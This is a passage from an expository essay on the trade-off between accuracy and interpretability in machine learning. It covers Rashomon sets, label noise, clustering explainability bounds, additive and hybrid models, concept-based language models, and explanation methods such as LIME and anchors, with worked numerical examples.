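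Noise also has an effect that doesn't fade with more data. The calculation that follows doesn't come from Rudin's papers. Suppose each outcome is a yes or a no, and chance reverses a share r of the labels, whatever the case. Let e be a model's clean error, its error on the original labels. On the new labels, the model counts as wrong when it was wrong and the label stayed the same, or when it was right and the label flipped. Its measured error is therefore

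(1 − r)e + r(1 − e) = r + (1 − 2r)e

The gap in error between any two models shrinks to 1 − 2r times its clean size. For a complex model with a clean error of 10 per cent and a simple one with 14 per cent, the gap falls from 4 percentage points to 4(1 − 2r).

| Share of labels flipped | Complex model's error | Simple model's error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 14% | 4 points |
| 0.2 | 26% | 28.4% | 2.4 points |
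| 0.4 | 42% | 42.8% | 0.8 points |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

With a margin of 1 point, the simple model is outside the Rashomon set when the labels are clean and inside it when 40 per cent have flipped. Semenova and colleagues prove that random flipping can't remove a model from the set when error is measured over the whole population. They also remark that flipping may leave the set unchanged because every error rate rises by the same amount, but the increases are equal only for models that start with the same error. In the second-to-last row, the complex model's error has risen by 32 points and the simple model's by 28.8.

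Label noise also makes the accuracy gap much harder to detect. Suppose the two models disagree in 4 per cent of cases, and the complex one is right in all of them. With clean labels, about 100 test cases are enough for the gap to be twice its standard error. With 40 per cent of the labels flipped, it takes about 2,500.

The simple model now loses very little measured accuracy, but it is as wrong as before about the underlying regularity. It still misjudges 14 cases in 100, while the complex model misjudges 10. How much this matters depends on where the noise comes from. If a hospital's records often give the wrong diagnosis, those errors don't change which diseases the patients have. The simple model then misdiagnoses four more patients in every hundred than the complex model, although the measured difference is less than one.

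In other cases, the outcome itself is noisy. Whether a released prisoner is arrested depends partly on luck, so the "clean" label can only mean the more likely outcome. A parole board that wants to predict arrests loses only 0.8 correct predictions per hundred by using the simple model. But a criminologist who uses it to identify which prisoners are more likely than not to be arrested will be wrong about four more in every hundred than with the more accurate model.

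Noise doesn't always make the gap small, either. If 40 per cent of the readings of the light with ten switches are wrong, the correct rule has a measured error of 40 per cent, while a small tree's is still 50 per cent. So Rudin goes too far when she concludes that the trade-off "does not exist in the presence of noisy outcomes". Her conclusion holds only if the simple models can represent the complex ones well enough, a condition she states earlier in the same essay.

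Clean data can also have large Rashomon sets. Semenova and colleagues studied models that use a cut-off to separate two groups of cases whose measurements follow overlapping bell curves. In their numerical checks, the set of good cut-offs was smallest when the centres of the curves were about two standard deviations apart. The set grew when the groups were closer together, because no cut-off worked well, and also when they were farther apart, because almost any cut-off between them worked well.

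### No free lunch, and no open books

Watson and Floridi reply to Rudin with the no-free-lunch theorem. According to this theorem, all learning methods are equally accurate on new cases when averaged over every possible set of outcomes. Suppose there are three new cases, each a yes or a no. There are eight possible sets of outcomes, and any model gets an average of 1.5 cases right across them.

This average gives equal weight to a world in which smoking and lung cancer are unrelated and one in which they are related. It therefore has little bearing on the problems people work on, where most of those possibilities never arise. It gives no support to complex models either, since they do no better than simple ones on it.

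Watson and Floridi are still right that nothing guarantees an interpretable model among the best ones. The ten-switch example shows this for small trees, without any theorem about averages. Rudin and colleagues concede that it is easy to construct tiny Rashomon sets by generating noiseless labels from a complicated function. They add that anyone who tries to imitate a black box with a simpler model is in this situation, because the black box's outputs contain no noise.

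Watson and Floridi also argue that companies would keep even simple models secret. Rudin agrees that companies have a motive to do so. A company can't charge for each use of three rules that anyone can copy. It also has a reason to make a secret model longer, because outsiders could work out a very short one from its outputs. Rudin suggests a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

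Secrecy doesn't affect whether accurate simple models exist, but it does affect the people assessed with them. A defendant who isn't allowed to see the three rules learns no more from them than from COMPAS.

### How far Rudin and her critics disagree

Rudin says that if the set of accurate models, called the Rashomon set, is large, it often contains an interpretable one, and she suspects that large sets are common. Crook and colleagues, who claim a trade-off only for some real-world tasks, attribute a stronger claim to her, that the Rashomon set typically includes a simple model for any given task.

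The two sides also have different tasks in mind. Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tabular data with meaningful inputs and noisy outcomes, such as criminal records and loan histories. Crook and colleagues rely on image recognition and language, where they think large networks have found patterns too intricate for a simple model to use. Rudin says in her later essay that complex networks dominate those fields.

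They do disagree about whether simple models could ever catch up there. Rudin argued that if a pattern is strong enough to help a black box, an interpretable model might find and use it too. Crook and colleagues think this is unlikely in domains where researchers spent decades designing inputs by hand without getting satisfactory results. Neither the ball argument nor the formula for noise can settle the disagreement, because neither shows whether any simple models are close to those networks.

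### Finding the simple model

Even if an accurate simple model exists, it may be hard to find. Finding the best short rule list or small tree is generally NP-hard, but many practical cases are much easier than the worst one. CORELS took under a minute to find its three rules and prove that no other list scored better on its criterion. Rudin and colleagues needed 8.1 seconds for the seven-leaf FICO tree and about 3 seconds for the additive model.

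A program called TreeFARMS lists every good small tree for a data set instead of returning a single one. One such list for the COMPAS data has 1,365 trees. Researchers have used these lists to check CART, an older program, and it rarely produced a listed tree even when they ran it repeatedly on different parts of the data. A poor result from CART is therefore weak evidence that no good small tree exists, and when Breiman gave trees a B, he may have been grading CART, his own program, rather than trees in general.

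The existence argument is most useful when a developer is deciding whether to search for a simpler model. Semenova and colleagues suggest first training several different kinds of model. If all of them predict about equally well, a search for a simpler one is likely to succeed. If the complex ones predict clearly better, it may be better to keep one of those. In Semenova and colleagues' experiments, two of the five kinds were already fairly simple, so a tie among all five meant that they already had a fairly simple model. The test is more useful when it prompts a search for an even simpler one, such as a decision tree with seven leaves instead of several hundred.

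Searching for a simple model also takes time. Rudin admits that interpretable models can take considerable effort and expertise to build, and that many organisations have nobody trained to build them. She thinks the effort is worthwhile when a flawed model could keep someone in prison.

### One of many equals

Suppose the search succeeds and a bank adopts a short, accurate model of who repays loans. Anyone can read the model and see exactly why it refused an applicant. It is much less clear whether the model also explains why people default, because many rival models fit the data equally well. This abundance of good models, called the Rashomon effect, is also what made a simple one likely to exist.

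Rudin and colleagues measured how much four models of the FICO data rely on three of the inputs. They scrambled one input at a time and recorded how much each model's loss increased.

| Model | Accuracy | External risk estimate | Credit inquiries in the last six months | Share of revolving credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | +18% | +1% | +3% |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | +15% | +1% | +12% |
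| Logistic regression | 73.1% | +2% | +2% | +23% |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | +1% | +8% | 0% |

The two-layer additive model is interpretable and has the highest accuracy, though the differences are within the margins of error. It makes no use of the share of revolving credit, which matters most to the logistic regression. An economist who read only the additive model might conclude that heavy borrowing on credit cards has nothing to do with default. This is the mistake that Breiman warned his colleagues about, and a simple model makes it more tempting because it is so easy to read. (Some of the differences may arise because the inputs overlap, so that one can stand in for another.)

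Equally accurate models can also make different decisions about the same person. Two models that are each right 72 per cent of the time could disagree about up to 56 per cent of applicants, if they were never wrong about the same applicant. A refused applicant can get a true and simple explanation of why one model refused her, even though another model, just as accurate, would have approved her loan.

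Rudin accepts that a predictive model needn't show what causes what. She sees the abundance of good models as an advantage, because experts can choose the one they find easiest to interpret. That is a good way to choose a predictive tool, but the fact that the chosen model is easy to interpret is no evidence that the world works the way the model does, because the experts chose it for that quality.

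Rudin recommends learning about the world with methods that don't depend on any single model. One of them, the Rashomon Importance Distribution, calculates how much each input matters across all the good models, and repeats this on many resampled versions of the data. An input that matters in nearly all of these models is a better candidate for a real influence than one that matters only in the model the bank chose. This resembles Levins's practice of trusting only the results that models with different false assumptions share, and it has the same weakness. If the bank never recorded whether applicants had lost their jobs, none of the good models can include job loss, and they may all rely on some input that is merely correlated with it.

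## Where simple models lose accuracy, and how much

The bank could use a short model because a few columns of its records predicted repayment about as well as all of them did. Some patterns can't be reduced to a few columns or rules, so a short model misses part of them. How much it misses depends on the pattern and on the terms the model may use.

### Ten switches and 1,024 leaves

The light with ten switches is the clearest case. It is on when an odd number of switches are up, a property mathematicians call parity. Flipping any switch turns the light on or off, so if all 1,024 settings are equally likely, a leaf of a decision tree is right only half the time unless its path tests all ten switches. A leaf that tests all ten covers a single setting, so a perfect tree needs 1,024 leaves.

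Smaller trees do very badly. If m leaves test all ten switches, the tree is right for a share

1/2 + m/2,048

of the settings. A tree with 100 leaves is already hard to follow, and it can be right at most 54.9 per cent of the time.

Other simple models lose less accuracy. A scorecard that gives one point for each raised switch and predicts "on" from five points upwards is right for 638 of the 1,024 settings, or 62 per cent. A tree with two leaves predicts every setting of the same light correctly if the data include a column that records whether the number of raised switches is odd.

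The loss also depends on which settings occur. If each switch is up only 1 per cent of the time, a model that always predicts "off" is right 91 per cent of the time.

However, new terms can't give every rule a short exact description. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules for which settings of ten switches turn on a light. In any fixed language, fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ descriptions are shorter than 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, so fewer than one rule in 16 million has an exact description that short. We therefore can't assume that a given rule has one. Short descriptions may still be common in practice, because people choose their languages to suit the rules they meet, and those rules aren't a random sample.

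### Computing the price for one data set

Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, measure what simplicity costs on a particular data set. They treat a model as something people read in steps, such as one coefficient or one split of a tree at a time. After each step the reader has a partial model, which has its own error. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the errors after each step, the difficulty of the reading is

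γc₁ + γ²c₂ + γ³c₃ + …

A large γ favours readings with few steps, while a small γ favours readings whose first steps are accurate. The price of interpretability is the accuracy an analyst gives up to reduce this difficulty to a chosen level.

Bertsimas and colleagues give an example that estimates a child's age from height and weight. The most accurate linear model adds 2.12 times the height and subtracts 0.94 times the weight, both on a standardised scale, and has a mean squared error of 0.25. The best model that uses height alone has an error of 0.42, so leaving out weight raises the error by 0.17. The table compares three ways to build up a model with both inputs. It uses the errors that Bertsimas and colleagues report, and the last two columns apply their formula.

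| Steps | Error after step 1 | Error after step 2 | Difficulty, γ = 1 | Difficulty, γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate model, height first | 1.13 | 0.25 | 1.38 | 36.3 |
| Most accurate model, weight first | 4.74 | 0.25 | 4.99 | 72.4 |
| Best single step each time | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 43.2 |

A reader who starts with the weight coefficient learns that heavier children are younger, which makes no sense on its own. The partial model's error is 4.74, worse than the 2.04 of a model with no inputs.

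If γ is 1, the third row is easier to read than the first but less accurate, so there is a trade-off between them. If γ is 10, the same data show no trade-off, because the first row is both easier to read and more accurate. An estimate of how much accuracy is lost by making a model interpretable therefore means little unless the analyst also says what counts as interpretable.

Counting splits or coefficients would miss some of these differences. Bertsimas and colleagues also compare two trees that distinguish two species of iris. Each has three splits and misclassifies two of 50 flowers, but one is easier to explain because its first split already sorts most flowers correctly, while the other's first split sorts them badly.

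### The proven price of describing groups simply

For one kind of problem, mathematicians have proved how much accuracy a simple model can lose. Suppose a shop wants to sort its customers into k groups of similar people. The k-medians method chooses k centres that minimise the total distance from each customer to the nearest centre, while k-means minimises the total of the squared distances. The boundaries between the best groups often depend on weighted combinations of age, income and other features that are hard to put into words.

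A threshold tree sorts data into k groups that people can describe. Each question in the tree concerns one feature, such as "Is the customer under 40?", and each leaf is one group. The price of explainability is the cost of the best such tree divided by the cost of the best unrestricted grouping, in the worst case over all data sets.

Dasgupta and colleagues posed the problem in *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (2020) and proved that the loss of accuracy grows at least as fast as the logarithm of k. In the data they use for the proof, the centres are random corners of a cube with a great many dimensions, and each point differs from its group's centre in one dimension. A question about any one dimension cuts stray points off many groups and assigns them to distant centres. Separating all k centres takes about log₂ k rounds of questions, and each round adds an error comparable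 to that of the original groups.

Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, settled the k-medians price almost exactly. They proved that it is at most

1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1))

The bound is 2 for two groups, 3.8 for ten and 6.2 for a hundred. They also constructed data sets that force a price of explainability close to the natural logarithm of k when k is large, so nobody can improve the bound by much. For k-means, it lies between a constant times k and a constant times k ln ln k. *SpEx* (2025) still lists these as the best known bounds.

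The upper bound for k-medians comes from a simple method that starts with the best unrestricted groups and picks thresholds at random, among those that separate centres, until every centre has its own leaf. Suppose a customer is 1 unit from the nearest centre and 100 units from each of nine others, which all lie in different directions. Few thresholds fall between the customer and the near centre, so the chance that the two end up in different leaves is only about 2.8 per cent. When that happens, the customer is assigned to a centre 100 units away instead of 1, which raises the expected distance to about 3.75. If the other centres are farther away, this separation becomes rarer but adds proportionally more distance, and the expected distance approaches 3.83, the exact bound for ten groups. K-means uses squared distances, so such separations add far more to the total, which helps to explain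 why it loses so much more accuracy.

These are worst cases, and the loss can be much smaller on ordinary data. *Explainable Clustering of Mixture Models* (2024) proves that, if the groups are well separated and few points stray far from their centres, the best tree's error is usually close to that of the best unrestricted clustering, even with many groups. However, Gupta and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always find a tree whose error is within a factor of about half the logarithm of k of the best tree's.

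The loss of accuracy also depends on which questions the tree may contain, as it did with the switches. *SpEx* describes a richer kind of tree that can reproduce any k-means grouping exactly, although its answers are arguably harder to explain. The proofs therefore apply only to trees with k leaves that test one feature at a time, not to explanations in general.

### Tables of records

Simple models do best on tables, where each row is a case and each column records something like age or income. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, tested generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input. They compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular data sets. Tuning the settings of each model took 68,500 runs in all. They conclude that for tabular data there is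 "no strict trade-off" between predictive performance and interpretability.

In Matthewson and Weisberg's sense, a strict trade-off means that improving one quality always makes the other worse. A few data sets on which an additive model does as well as the best black box are enough to refute a strict trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, though the additive model might still lose several points on other data sets.

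*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) gives a likely place to look for such losses. Additive models compete well with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones, but they do worse when the outcome depends mainly on interactions among many inputs. Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Suppose the risk of a fall is 10 per cent for patients who take neither of two drugs, 20 per cent for those who take either one, and 60 per cent for those who take both. If the four groups are equally large, the additive model that fits these percentages best is wrong by 7.5 points for every group:

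| | True risk | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither drug | 10% | 2.5% |
| Drug A only | 20% | 27.5% |
| Drug B only | 20% | 27.5% |
| Both drugs | 60% | 52.5% |

Adding one term for the combination of the two drugs removes the error and keeps the model easy to read. But the number of possible terms grows quickly as terms combine more inputs. The 23 inputs in FICO's credit data form 253 pairs and 1,771 triples. Parity is the extreme case, because only a term that involves all ten switches improves accuracy.

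The measured accuracy gap also depends on which models the simple one is compared with. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures*, boosted trees generally predict better than deep networks on tabular data. Comparing an additive model only with neural networks could therefore understate how far it falls short of the most accurate models.

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a larger comparison limited to interpretable methods, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 methods on 216 real data sets, in more than 700,000 training runs. For regression, where the outcome is a number, there was a clear ranking, led by explainable boosting machines, a modern kind of additive model, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. For classification into two categories, no method led consistently, and the measured characteristics of a data set did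 not reliably predict which method would do best.

The choice of classifier still matters for a single data set. If two methods each win by 4 points on half of the data sets, they tie on average, but a developer who picks the wrong one for their data loses 4 points, so developers have to try several. Because Billa and colleagues included neither boosted trees nor tabular foundation models (networks trained in advance on many tables), their results can't show how much accuracy the best interpretable method loses compared with a black box. The "interpretability tax" they report refers to training time, which was much longer for methods that search for the sparsest model.

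Their list of methods shows how loosely people use the word "interpretable". They count a decision tree as interpretable because a person can work through it by hand, and an additive model because each of its parts has a meaning. They also include nearest neighbours, which predicts a new case's outcome from the most similar past cases, because its procedure is easy to understand. But to check one of its predictions by hand, a person might have to compare the new case with every row of the table. Rudin's standard is stricter, since the models Rudin calls simple must fit on an index card or a piece of paper.

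Credit scoring shows why such comparisons are hard to turn into a general figure. *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) describes a trade-off between logistic regression, which lenders can interpret, and tree ensembles, which predict better. But in Rudin and colleagues' results for the FICO data, logistic regression did at least as well as boosted trees. Both can be right because lenders collect different data.

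### What a fixed data set can't measure

Benchmarks hold the data fixed, so they may exaggerate how much accuracy a simple model loses. From 2007 on, Rudin worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York City's manholes. The data included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and records of underground cables dating back to the 1880s. Boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression. But the power engineers could read the logistic regression, and their comments helped Rudin's team find problems in the data and redefine the task. Rudin says this made the predictions more accurate overall.

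*Interpretable Machine Learning* makes the same criticism of benchmarks in general, since nobody cleans the data or changes the measure of success after seeing what a model has learned. The manhole project supports this criticism but doesn't quite show that the final model should be simple. A team could use a readable model to repair its data, then train a black box on the repaired data. This would not have improved accuracy on the manhole data, but it might where interactions between variables matter.

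### Why pixels and words are harder

For images and language, the case for complex models is that networks can learn their own features. A feature is anything a model computes from its raw inputs and uses to make a prediction. Early machine learning researchers designed features by hand or derived simple ones with general-purpose methods. Crook and colleagues point out that neither approach worked well enough for images or language, and that deep networks did better than both once they could learn their own features. These learned features combine many inputs in intricate ways, and the information is spread over many parts of the network.

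Simple rules are hard to write in terms of raw pixels. If a handwritten 1 is a vertical stroke one pixel wide, moving it one pixel to the right makes every previously dark pixel white. A rule based on particular pixels then fails, although anyone can see that the figure is still a 1. The rule needs a term such as "vertical stroke", and someone has to define it in pixels for every position, thickness and slant.

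People find it hard to write down the features that identify an object, even one they recognise easily. Almost everyone can pick out a chair, but nobody has written down what makes a set of pixels a chair. Crook and colleagues give two reasons. People reason with concepts far more abstract than pixels, and they often can't translate those concepts into a form a computer can use. Even where they can, there may be too many features to write out by hand.

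Decades of failure to find a short model for recognising chairs don't prove that none exists. Researchers who knew only decision trees could have studied the ten switches for years before someone thought of counting. Still, most rules have no short description in any given language. If recognising chairs is one of those rules, we would expect these failures, and anyone who thinks it does have a short description needs to produce it.

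Rudin accepts that complex networks dominate these fields but attributes this to their lack of noise. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, whereas whether someone is arrested within two years depends partly on chance. This label noise shrinks the measurable gap between models. She says that neural networks have made almost no progress on many noisy problems "because they can't".

But noise can't be the whole explanation. Predicting the next word is a noisy problem, since "She put the cup on the" might be followed by "table", "shelf" or "floor", yet very large networks are by far the best at it. Problems without noise don't always need a complex model either. In Semenova and colleagues' experiments, the simpler models also did well at recognising forged banknotes and at telling handwritten 4s from 9s.

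The inputs a model is given explain more of the pattern. A column for age or prior offences records a concept that somebody thought useful, so much of the work of finding features was done before the modelling began. Nobody has done that work for a photograph or a page of text. Letting a network learn the features and keeping only the last steps simple may therefore make models of images and language easier to follow.

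### Networks that compare pictures with examples

Prototype networks take this approach to images. They store small patches of their training pictures, compare parts of a new picture with those patches, and add up the similarities. For a picture of a bird, the explanation might be that its head looks like one stored head and its wing looks like one stored wing.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* claims that interpretable vision networks lose no accuracy even on the most challenging benchmarks, and cites six papers on such networks as evidence, including a 2019 paper by Chen and colleagues on a prototype network. Rudin is an author of both the review and the 2019 paper, so comparisons by other researchers would be stronger evidence. The claim is consistent with her later remark that hugely complex networks dominate vision, because a prototype network is a deep network with a readable final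 step.

That final step is simple for the user, but the rest is as complex as before. A person can see which two patches the network matched, but not whether it matched them by colour, shape or texture. Seeing the match may be enough for someone who wants to know which parts of the picture mattered. It isn't enough for someone who wants to know whether the network would still recognise the bird in poor light, because that depends on which of these features the network compares.

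The same review describes a hypothetical choice between a black-box robotic surgeon and a less accurate human one. It treats the choice as moot once someone builds an interpretable robotic surgeon. That is true, but a patient who needs surgery before then still has to choose between the two.

### A language model with named concepts

The company Guide Labs has applied a similar idea to language. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters. Madsen and colleagues built the explanation into the model, whereas most attempts to explain a language model begin after its training, for example with sparse autoencoders, which look for meaningful patterns in its internal activity.

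They first needed a vocabulary. A program extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and another program labelled over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text with these concepts. The model has to express its internal state as a combination of named concepts and an unnamed remainder before it can choose a word. Each possible word then gets a score that is an exact sum:

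score = contributions of the named concepts + contribution of the remainder

Users can see which concepts raised a word's score and can strengthen or suppress a concept to change what the model writes. The remainder is there because no fixed list of concepts can cover everything in a text.

The company's most prominent figure for the loss in accuracy is that Steerling-8B comes within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size. But those models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Some of the gap may therefore come from Steerling-8B having had less training, and the comparison can't show how much comes from the concepts.

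In a second experiment, Madsen and colleagues separated the two by training models with and without the concept layer, in two different designs, across a thousandfold range of computing power. They report that the concepts shift the exponents of the scaling curves by a small, fixed amount, and that the accuracy lost to interpretability doesn't grow with scale. The second claim depends on which exponents they mean. If they mean the exponents that set how fast error falls as computing power increases, even a constant shift widens the gap between models with and without the layer, though perhaps very slowly. With a shift of 0.001, a thousandfold increase in computing power would widen the gap by about 0.7 per cent.

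They also found that their measures of interpretability improved as the models grew. For instance, larger models predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the unnamed remainder. This is encouraging, because a large remainder would mean that much of a model's behaviour has no explanation in the company's vocabulary. However, they did not measure whether a person can predict what a model will write, and all of these results come from the company that built the models.

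Steerling-8B is itself complex. The concept layer holds about 4 per cent of the parameters, and the more than 7 billion others determine which concepts apply in a way that nobody can read. Even the readable part may involve thousands of contributions to a single word. Users will usually look at only the largest few, which may leave out something important. Madsen and colleagues have made only the last step, from concepts to words, exact.

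### Short rules for the easy cases

A hybrid model keeps the whole explanation simple for only some cases. It applies short rules where they work well and sends the rest to a black box. In *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) define a model's transparency as the share of cases that the rules decide. At a transparency of 0 the black box decides every case, and at 1 the rules do.

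With invented figures, we can see how a hybrid could move the frontier. Suppose 70 per cent of cases are easy.

| | Error on easy cases | Error on hard cases | Error overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short rules alone | 8% | 40% | 17.6% |
| Black box alone | 8% | 30% | 14.6% |
| Hybrid | 8% | 30% | 14.6% |

The hybrid is as accurate as the black box, and 70 per cent of people get a short, exact reason for their result. If the black box had an error of 7 per cent on the easy cases, the hybrid would be 0.7 percentage points less accurate overall than the black box. The benefit depends on having a short rule that identifies the easy cases, since otherwise nobody could follow why a case goes to the black box.

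The remaining 30 per cent get no such reason, and they may not be a random 30 per cent. Jabbar Zare and colleagues reproduce a hybrid for predicting whether someone will reoffend, which two of them and another researcher had trained earlier on the COMPAS data:

1. If the person has no prior crimes and is 30 or older, predict no reoffending.
2. Otherwise, if the person has more than five prior crimes and is between 24 and 30, predict reoffending.
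3. Otherwise, if the person has one to three prior crimes and is 30 or older, predict no reoffending.
4. Otherwise, use a random forest.

None of the three rules applies to defendants under 24, so they all go to the random forest, as does a 40-year-old with four prior crimes. This means a 20-year-old first offender gets no reason, though a 35-year-old first offender gets a one-line reason.

Jabbar Zare and colleagues measure this inequality as the largest difference between groups in the share of cases that the rules decide. If the rules decide 80 per cent of one group's cases and 55 per cent of another's, the disparity is 25 percentage points. They tested four ways of training hybrids on three standard data sets and found substantial disparities when the rules and the black box both decided many cases. They also found that chance can determine who gets a readable decision, because hybrids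 that predict about equally well can differ in whether they assign the same person to the rules or to the black box.

In the experiments with training methods that search for an exact optimum, a limit on the disparity between groups reduced it significantly, with only a marginal effect on accuracy and rule length. Equal treatment gives a young defendant the same chance of a readable decision as an older one, but it doesn't give a reason to anyone whose case still goes to the black box.

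## Simple summaries of complex models

When a hybrid model sends a person's case to the black box, that person can still get an explanation, because the black box can be described in simpler terms after training. The black box keeps all its predictive accuracy, but the explanation loses some fidelity to it.

### Whether a perfect explanation would replace the model

Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the black box completely would equal it, and nobody would need the original. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which proposed a method for explaining black boxes, had already conceded that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model.

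The argument works for an explanation that gives an output for every input, which is what Rudin means by the word. Suppose a network with a million parameters controls the light with ten switches, and an engineer finds that it turns the light on exactly when an odd number of switches are up. This rule reproduces the network's output for all 1,024 switch settings, so she could use it instead of the network. If a black box is still worth keeping, nobody has found a simple model that matches it on every input.

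But an explanation can also state a single fact about a model. "The model refuses everyone who has missed three payments" and "Changing the postcode never changes the result" might both be true of every applicant. Neither statement could replace the model, because neither determines most of its decisions. They are abstractions of the kind Strevens's procedure produces, and Rudin's argument doesn't apply to them.

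Rudin also objects that an explanation that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong 10 per cent of the time, so nobody can trust either the explanation or the black box. This is less serious if the explainer can run the black box, because they can compare the two outputs in each case and withhold the explanation if the outputs differ. One person in ten then gets no explanation, but nobody gets one that contradicts their own result.

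An explanation can match a model's outputs for the wrong reason, and comparing outputs won't reveal this. Rudin thinks this happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores. The linear model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, so ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and might not use race.

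An invented example shows how this could happen. A black box uses only age, and gives a risk score of 9 at age 20 and 3 at ages 30 and 40. In the data, everyone in group A is 20 or 40, and everyone in group B is 30. The formula

score = 15 − 0.3 × age − 3 (for group B only)

reproduces every score in the data, although the black box doesn't use the group. The error appears only when someone runs the black box on a case that the data lack. For a 30-year-old in group A, the formula gives 6 and the black box gives 3.

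### Methods that use the model's internals

Crook and colleagues accept that Rudin's worry may be justified for methods that use only a model's inputs and outputs, but not for methods that also use its internal workings. Many of the latter produce saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the result. Crook and colleagues cite a test by Adebayo and colleagues of whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. Guided backpropagation failed the test, but two other methods passed, including the plain gradient, which measures how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly.

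Failing the test is more informative than passing it. A map that fails doesn't depend on what the network has learned, so it can't explain the network, but a map that passes could still be wrong. Crook and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they treat passing as a demonstration of fidelity.

Rudin also objects that saliency maps leave out too much. In her example, the map for why a picture might show a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the map for why it might show a flute. The maps show which parts of the picture the network used, but not how it used them.

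Crook and colleagues agree that the maps are incomplete and could miss a small influence from something like race. They reply that an incomplete explanation can be enough to expose a fault, and that the detail in a complete one might make the fault hard to see. For the program that recognised horses by a watermark, a map that highlighted the watermark would have been enough. This defence works for finding faults but not for ruling them out, because the model may have used a harmful feature even if the map highlights only harmless ones.

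### A summary that holds near one case

Ribeiro and colleagues' method, LIME, explains one prediction at a time. To explain why a program classified a document as it did, LIME

1. makes thousands of variants of the document by deleting words at random,
2. runs the program on each variant,
3. gives more weight to the variants closest to the original, and
4. fits a linear model that gives a weight to each of a few words.

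In general, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L is the misfit between g and the black box f, π is the weight for closeness, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For text and images, Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty to zero for up to K words or image patches and to infinity for more. The user therefore chooses how simple the explanation will be, and LIME looks for the best fit at that length.

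An example from the LIME paper shows how useful an explanation of a few words can be. A program that sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist ones was right about 94 per cent of the posts held back for testing. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheist group. The test score did not expose the problem, because the test posts had the same headers.

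A local summary can be both simple and accurate because it covers so little. Take the function x² near x = 1, where the line 2x − 1 touches the curve. The difference between them is

x² − (2x − 1) = (x − 1)²

so the line is off by at most 0.01 within a distance of 0.1, and by up to 1 within a distance of 1. Making the scope ten times as wide makes the largest error a hundred times as large.

Fitting the line to the whole range instead of the single point halves the largest error. Using several lines, each covering part of the range, can make that error as small as we like, but makes the explanation longer.

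| Distance from x = 1 | Largest error of 2x − 1 | Largest error of the best single line | Lines needed to keep the error at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 10 |

The local line is therefore still subject to the trade-off between fidelity and simplicity. It is both simple and accurate only near one point, which can make it irrelevant to the question someone is asking. The line gives a nearly perfect answer if the question is what happens when x rises from 1 to 1.05. But if x falls from 1 to −1, the output stays the same, while the line predicts a fall from 1 to −3. A loan applicant considering a new job at twice her salary has a similar problem if her LIME explanation is based only on small changes to her income.

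LIME's setting for how quickly the weights fall with distance determines the explanation's scope, but a person who sees only the list of words doesn't know that scope. LIME can also estimate how well its line fits the variants it made, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users this estimate. A good fit on those variants doesn't show whether the line holds for changes larger than any of them. The choice of terms also limits the explanation. If a model labels every sepia photograph "retro", LIME can't express that simple rule by listing patches of the picture.

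### Rules that state where they apply

Two years after LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues proposed rules, called anchors, that state which cases they apply to. An anchor is a set of conditions under which the black box almost always gives the same result. Its coverage is the share of all cases that meet the conditions, and its precision is the share of the covered cases that get that result. Here are three rules for refusals among 1,000 invented loan applicants.

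| Conditions | Applicants covered | Refused | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment | 300 | 240 | 80% | 30% |
| Missed a payment, income under £20,000 | 200 | 190 | 95% | 20% |
| Missed a payment, income under £20,000, loan over £5,000 | 80 | 80 | 100% | 8% |

The last rule is short and has no exceptions among these applicants, even though the model could be enormous. This is possible because the rule doesn't cover the other 92 per cent of cases. A rule can also be exact over a wide range if its claim is weaker. "If x is greater than 1, so is x²" has no exceptions, but it doesn't specify how large x² is.

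A perfectly precise rule may still not answer the applicant's question, because it gives conditions that are enough for a refusal when she wants to know what would be enough for an approval. An applicant covered by the last rule, which has three conditions, might conclude that she should ask for a smaller loan. This would rarely help, because the table shows that the bank refused 110 of the 120 applicants who met the first two conditions but asked for £5,000 or less.

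### Computing the frontier

LIME and most other methods return one explanation. *Synthesizing Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Models* (Torfah, Shah and colleagues, 2021) presents a program that computes the whole frontier between fidelity and simplicity for small decision diagrams, which resemble decision trees except that branches can rejoin. The program finds one diagram on the frontier, then searches separately for diagrams with higher fidelity and for simpler ones, and repeats this until it finds no more.

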